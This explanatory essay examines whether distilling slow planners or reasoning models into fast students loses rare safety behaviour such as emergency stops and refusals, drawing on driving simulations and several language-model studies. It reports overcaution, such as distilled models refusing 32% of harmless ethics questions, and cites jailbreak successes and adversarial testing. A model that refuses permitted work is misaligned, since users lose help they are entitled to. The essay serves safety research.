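3. They run both planner and student from the same starting state in every scene. The simulator pauses while the planner computes, so its slowness does not count against it.
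4. They record the two results for each scene as a pair.
5. They search separately for further failures of the student and of the planner, then test each one in the scenes that defeated the other. They count these failures separately, because the search oversamples danger.
6. They repeat the test with new scenes whenever they retrain the student, because the earlier results apply only to the earlier version.

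The table shows invented results for steps 1 to 4, with 3,000 scenes in each row.

| Situation | Planner fails | Student fails | Only student fails | Only planner fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled lorry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mattress on the road | 6 | 45 | 41 | 2 |
| Sudden cut-in | 150 | 153 | 12 | 9 |
| Blowing plastic bag | 15 | 240 | 230 | 5 |

For stalled lorries, the 3/n rule supports a failure rate below one in 1,000 for both systems. In the mattress tests, the student crashed in 41 scenes that the planner handled, while the planner crashed in only two that the student handled. Distillation has clearly lost some of the planner's ability to deal with the mattress, and the engineers can look for the cause. The plastic bag tests show that the student has also become too cautious.

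Cut-ins caused the most crashes, but both systems crashed in 141 scenes, and the difference between 12 and 9 could easily be due to chance, so copying the planner more closely would help little. The engineers should first give the planner much more time in those 141 scenes to find out whether it could have avoided the crashes.

To estimate the risk on the road, the engineers multiply each failure rate by how often the situation occurs. If a mattress emergency arises once in a million states, the student's failure rate of 1.5% means 1.5 crashes per 100 million states, compared with 0.2 for the planner. The engineers would need to test about 200 million states of ordinary driving for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the student's mattress crashes.

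## Whether the same problem arises when language models imitate slower reasoning

A language model can also plan before it answers, by writing out a long chain of reasoning, comparing several attempts or consulting other models. This often improves the answer but takes more time and computing power, so developers train faster models on the results. Here the slow reasoning is the planner, the text so far is the state, and the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word) is the action. The counterpart of an emergency stop is a response that is seldom needed but matters a great deal, such as refusing to help with a weapon.

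### Iterated distillation and amplification

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed building very capable AI systems through repeated distillation. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra's summary of the proposal, starts from a trade-off. Reinforcement learning with a broad goal can discover strategies that no human would think of, but it optimises an imperfect measure of what people want. Imitating people is safer but limits the system to human ability. Christiano's scheme tries to exceed that limit while using only imitation or similarly narrow training. Cotra's example is a personal assistant:

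1. A person trains a model to do the job as that person would.
2. The person then works with many copies of the model. One copy schedules meetings, another orders lunch and another balances the client's budget. This team is slower than a single copy but makes better decisions, so Christiano calls the step amplification.
3. Developers train a new model to reproduce the team's decisions quickly, which is the distillation.
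4. The person works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats.

Expert iteration has the same structure but uses a tree search instead of the team. Christiano's scheme depends on distillation preserving everything important that the person values. If one round loses a rare behaviour, the assistants in the next round will lack it too. The scheme also requires that amplification not introduce harmful aims, and that some people can keep improving their results by delegating. Christiano leaves the exact procedures open.

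Errors can compound from round to round. Suppose the team combines ten of the model's answers into each decision, each answer has an independent 1% chance of a harmful error, and a single such error makes the decision harmful. Then 9.6% of the team's decisions are harmful (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096). If a new model copies these decisions faithfully and a similar team combines ten of its answers, the rate rises to 63%.

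Christiano's remedy is to have three copies of the model discuss a problem, propose actions and vote on them. If two sound copies could always outvote a faulty one, an error rate of 1% would fall to about 0.03%. But the error rate falls this much only if the copies fail independently. If the model misses one rare kind of danger 80% of the time, a majority of three copies will miss it about 90% of the time.

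### Errors that must not happen even once

In *learning with catastrophes* (2016), Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that even one occurrence is unacceptable. Good average performance cannot rule one out, so he judges a learner separately on the probability of a catastrophe and on the reward it earns if there is none.

Christiano's method assumes that developers have an "oracle" during training, such as a human reviewer, who can judge whether any record of the system's behaviour is catastrophic. The oracle can also judge invented situations, so training can begin before the system has acted. Once the system is in use, there is no time to consult the oracle. In principle, developers could run the system in every possible situation, add each catastrophe to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until none remained. Christiano notes that a competent learner would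 eventually stop causing catastrophes this way, but the number of situations grows exponentially, so the search is impractical.

Christiano suggests adversarial training as a substitute. A second model simulates the environment and is trained to cause a catastrophe. Each catastrophe it causes becomes training data for both models, and the system acts in the real world only after it has avoided catastrophe for a set number of games in a row. Such a streak is evidence of a low failure rate only against that adversary, and Christiano doubts that the method can work on its own. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested the idea on a filter that rejects text in which someone is injured, with people using a software tool to search for the filter's failures.

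Christiano has also proposed verification, which means proving that no input makes the fast model behave badly. It is hard to define "badly" for every input. One option is to use a slow, trusted model as the definition and check the fast model against it, much as Christensen and colleagues checked their networks against a table.

Another of his remedies is to inspect the model's internal workings. He expects this to be more useful for "malign" failures, in which a model uses its abilities to do harm, because the model can only have acquired those abilities by using them in training. By contrast, a model that has lost its emergency stop usually lacks the ability altogether, so inspecting what it does during training may reveal nothing wrong.

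### Turning reasoning into direct answers

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn to give the results of slow reasoning without doing the reasoning. The title uses psychologists' terms for deliberate (System 2) and automatic (System 1) thinking. Llama-2-70B-chat was both teacher and student. As the teacher, it wrote intermediate text before answering. The researchers discarded that text and trained the student to produce the final answer directly.

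The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the judging task, it gives agreement with human judges.

| Task | Direct answer, before training | Slow method | Direct answer, after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Answering questions that include a misleading opinion | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
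| Judging which of two responses is better | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| School mathematics | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

In the first four tasks, the student matched or beat the slow method with much less compute. It used four tokens to judge a pair of responses, while the slow method used about 2,100.

Distillation failed completely in mathematics, where the student scored 7%. A plausible explanation is that these problems require several calculations in sequence, and a direct answer leaves no room to write them down. Wrong labels are less likely to be the cause, because about 57% of the training answers were correct. The student was also no smaller than its teacher. Yu and colleagues mention an earlier study that removed the reasoning steps gradually, which helped greatly but still did not match explicit reasoning.

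Yu and colleagues' way of filtering the data could also remove rare behaviour. In several tasks they ran the slow method repeatedly on each question, kept the majority answer and dropped the question if there was no majority. The filter improved the student's score on the letter task, which was only 87.5% without it. But if the slow method detected a hidden danger in only three out of eight attempts, the majority answer would miss the danger, and the student would be trained to miss it every time. They did not test such cases.

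### Scoring every token the student writes

On-policy distillation lets the student write its own answer and uses the teacher to score each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) cites DAgger as an inspiration. Its objective is to minimise the reverse KL divergence

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t}) - \log \pi_T(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1..t})\big]$$

where π is the student, π_T is the teacher and x₁..ₜ is the text so far. Suppose the student begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure", to which it gives a probability of 90% and the teacher 1%. The penalty for that token is log(0.9/0.01), or about 4.5. If the student happens to begin with "Sorry", to which it gives 10% and the teacher 99%, the penalty is about −2.3, which is a reward. Reinforcement learning would usually give one score for the whole reply, so it would not show which word was the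 mistake.

Each token's score reflects only the probability the teacher assigns to it given the preceding text. In one example, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher's scores penalised the phrases that led to this mistake, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from them. If a student has already begun to explain how to make a poison, the teacher may likewise assign quite a high probability to the next step. The correction has to come at the start, just as a planner has to take over before a crash becomes unavoidable.

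The reverse KL divergence is also "mode-seeking", so the student tends to settle on one of the teacher's behaviours instead of reproducing all of them. Suppose the teacher adds a safety warning to 5% of its answers to some question. A student that never gives the warning but otherwise matches the teacher has a reverse KL divergence of only log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. The forward KL divergence, which averages over the teacher's outputs, would grow without limit as the student's probability of giving a warning approached zero. Thinking Machines lists mode-seeking as an advantage, and it often is one, but it also means that a student can drop a rare warning with little increase in the reverse KL divergence.

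In another experiment, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to restore behaviour that a model had lost. The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B, which already followed instructions well, on internal company documents. It learned facts about the company but became worse at following instructions. Mixing ordinary chat into the training data helped, but no mixture preserved the original performance. The researchers then ran on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

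| Model | Company knowledge (%) | Following instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| Same, then on-policy distillation | 41 | 83 |

The model recovered most of what it had lost and kept its new knowledge. The same method might help a distilled driving policy that has forgotten how to brake, since engineers could use an earlier copy of the policy as its teacher. But almost any chat prompt gives a model practice in following instructions. A model that had lost a refusal behaviour would probably regain it only if the prompts included requests it should refuse.

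On-policy distillation is now common. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used more than ten specialised teachers to train its flagship model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. However, *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a researcher's blog post, summarises a paper that found the method's token-by-token signal brittle over long sequences.

### Keeping only the teacher's likeliest tokens

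At each position in a text, a teacher model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which can contain more than 100,000 tokens. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that storing all these probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes. Developers who compute the probabilities in advance therefore often store only those of the K most likely tokens at each position.

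Suppose someone asks whether two cleaning products are safe to use together, and the teacher's reply can begin with one of four words. The table compares storing the two most probable words with Anshumann and colleagues' proposed method, which samples tokens according to the teacher's probabilities.

| First word | Teacher (%) | Student's target, top two (%) | Average target, random draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
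| "Yes" | 60 | 66.7 | 60 |
| "Usually" | 30 | 33.3 | 30 |
| "First" | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| "Warning" | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A student that learns the top-two target perfectly will never begin with a warning. Leaving the stored probabilities at 60% and 30% instead of rescaling them does not help. Anshumann and colleagues show that the gradient for token i is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = S\,p_i - t_i$$

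where x is the student's raw score for the token, p is its probability, t is the stored teacher probability and S is the sum of the stored probabilities, here 0.9. Training settles where the gradient is zero, so "Yes" still ends up at 0.6/0.9, or 66.7%. For "Warning", t is zero, and training lowers its probability for as long as any remains.

With 12 random draws, "Warning" appears at least once about 31% of the time. When it appears once, it gets a weight of one twelfth. Its average weight across many similar questions is therefore the correct 3%, though its weight in any one sample is noisy.

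Anshumann and colleagues trained students with 300 million parameters both ways and measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The error was 4.7% with the top 12 tokens and 0.8% with about 12 random ones, compared with 0.7% for the full distribution. The student trained on the top 12 also predicted text less well than one trained without a teacher. They did not count warnings or refusals, so the mathematics implies the loss of a particular rare output, but their tests do not show it.

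Truncation removes responses that are unlikely for a given question, however common the question is, so it keeps a likely response to a rare question. If the teacher refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, the refusal will be among its top tokens.

Some on-policy methods truncate differently, in a way that can remove even a likely refusal. Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains that with the reverse KL divergence, developers keep the tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. Suppose the student's top two opening tokens are "Sure" and "Yes", while the teacher gives each of them 1% and gives "Sorry" 98%. If the program keeps only "Sure" and "Yes" and rescales, the teacher's probability for each becomes 50%. Keeping more tokens reduces this risk.

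### Refusals and caution in distilled reasoning models

Comparisons between a reasoning teacher and its students are rare. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, tested six students of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made the students by training existing models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on 800,000 examples. The models had to identify risky content in multiple-choice questions and respond to risky requests. To count as "responsible", a reply to a risky request had to offer constructive guidance.

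Zhang and colleagues report averages for the students with and without R1, and R1's own approximate scores follow from the difference.

| Models | Risky content identified (%) | Requests refused (%) | Responsible replies (%) | Harmful replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, before distillation | 76.2 | 60.7 | 55.6 | 5.6 |
| Teacher, DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4 | 67.6 | 67.2 | 0.7 |
| Students | 74.0 | 59.4 | 50.7 | 3.1 |
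| Students after extra safety training | 83.1 | 66.9 | 65.9 | 1.6 |

The students gave harmful replies more than four times as often as their teacher. They were still less harmful on average than the models they started from, mainly because the weakest of those models improved a great deal. The two safest original models gave no harmful replies before distillation, but afterwards one gave them 1.3% of the time and the other 0.9%.

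The last row shows the results after Zhang and colleagues trained the students further on about 50,000 examples, a mix of safety instructions and reasoning problems. The students then refused almost as often as R1 originally had, with little loss of reasoning ability. They were therefore large enough to learn to refuse more often, so their earlier, lower refusal rate was more likely due to unsuitable or insufficient training examples.

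However, copying R1 perfectly would not have made the students safe, because R1's apparent caution depended heavily on the test. Zhang and colleagues cite a test by the security company Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which all 50 harmful prompts succeeded against R1.

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled reasoning models with ordinary versions trained to follow instructions, with mixed results.

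| Behaviour | Ordinary models (%) | Distilled reasoning models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Declined questions about events after their training data ended | 24.5 | 8.2 |
| Refused harmless questions about ethics | 0.5 | 32.0 |
| Gave stereotyped replies to neutral prompts | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Leaked private data after examples of refusing to | 22.4 | 5.1 |

The distilled models became too cautious about ethics and not cautious enough about things they could not know, a difference that a single refusal rate would have hidden. Kini and colleagues did not test the teacher models, so their results cannot show which changes the distilled models inherited and which came from imperfect copying.

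The reasoning that developers use as training data may be unsafe. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined distilled reasoning after a model trained on it kept giving harmful answers. In some examples, the reasoning never identified the request as harmful. In others, it alternated between complying and refusing, or included dangerous details. A student model could learn these patterns even from an example that ended in a refusal.

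*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the first sentence of one distilled model's reasoning largely determined whether the model refused. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually. The researchers suggest that a student trained to imitate reasoning may copy how the reasoning looks without everything it does. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

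Training directly on refusals can also backfire. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), researchers trained three models on a teacher's responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. All three became easier to jailbreak. When the researchers used only simple refusals, jailbreak success fell by 1.7 and 6.7 percentage points for two of the models, compared with before training, but rose by 7.0 points for the third. All three models became worse at mathematics with either dataset.

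### When safety behaviour transferred well

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, obtained much better results by making safety the purpose of distillation. Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had learned from safety-related text throughout its initial training. Such models tend to stay safe when developers later train them on something else, but this one had weak general abilities. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, had the same number of parameters but ordinary initial training. It wrote responses to prompts from the teacher's safety data, and the teacher's probabilities for each token guided its training. All the models compared also received the same conventional safety training.

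The researchers then trained the models on school mathematics, which can weaken safety even though the data are harmless. The average success rate of harmful requests across four sets of tests rose by 5.00 percentage points for the distilled student and 11.58 for a model with conventional safety training alone. The student also scored 48.2% on tests of general ability, while the teacher scored 27.4%. Shang and colleagues report that the benefit required both the special teacher and on-policy training. They also improved larger students from the Llama family by matching up the models' different vocabularies.

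This is good evidence that distillation can transfer safety in a form that resists forgetting. It is weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because the distillation prompts were full of dangerous topics, which would be far less common in data chosen only to improve reasoning.

A student can learn caution from an overcautious teacher without refusing harmless requests itself. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a modified teacher that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student became safer through on-policy distillation but did not start refusing harmless requests. By contrast, *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that training on another model's safety data raised one distilled model's safety by 25.3% but reduced reasoning ability in every pair of models tested.

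### Where the comparison with planners breaks down

Engineers who distil a planner can often calculate how bad a mistake would be. The ACAS X table scores every advisory, a driving simulator detects collisions, and the rules of Go determine who has won. No simulator can calculate every possible consequence of a language model giving a stranger bad medical advice or writing code with a hidden flaw. VIPER's weights, counterfactual replay and the backward search from a collision all depend on such calculations, so developers cannot apply them directly to most conversations.

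Developers instead rely on people or other models to judge the text. Those judges can miss harm, especially when a capable model writes something that looks innocent. Christiano therefore argues that the oracle for a powerful system should be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system. If the judge and the student have learned from similar data, they may also miss the same dangers, as two driving components can when they share a camera.

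The teacher's choices are also harder to check when the teacher is a language model. A planner given more time usually gets closer to the best action under a known score. A language model has no such score to guide longer reasoning, and the unsafe reasoning that distilled models learned from shows that long deliberation can still lead to bad choices.

Developers also cannot list every prompt the way Christensen and colleagues listed every grid point. *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that a failure too rare to show up in a billion test runs can become much more likely when the inputs change. People also search for prompts that cause harmful answers, and once they share one that works, a situation that was rare in testing can become common.

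In other respects, language models are easier to protect than cars. The teacher and student usually receive the same text, so the teacher has no input that the student lacks. Developers can stop a response at any token and get the teacher's choice of next token with one quick computation instead of a new search. There is also often time to pass a difficult request to a slower model, and declining to answer doesn't create the collision risk that sudden braking does. But needless refusals are still a problem, and a distilled model that refuses a third of harmless ethics questions would be unreliable at identifying which requests to pass on.
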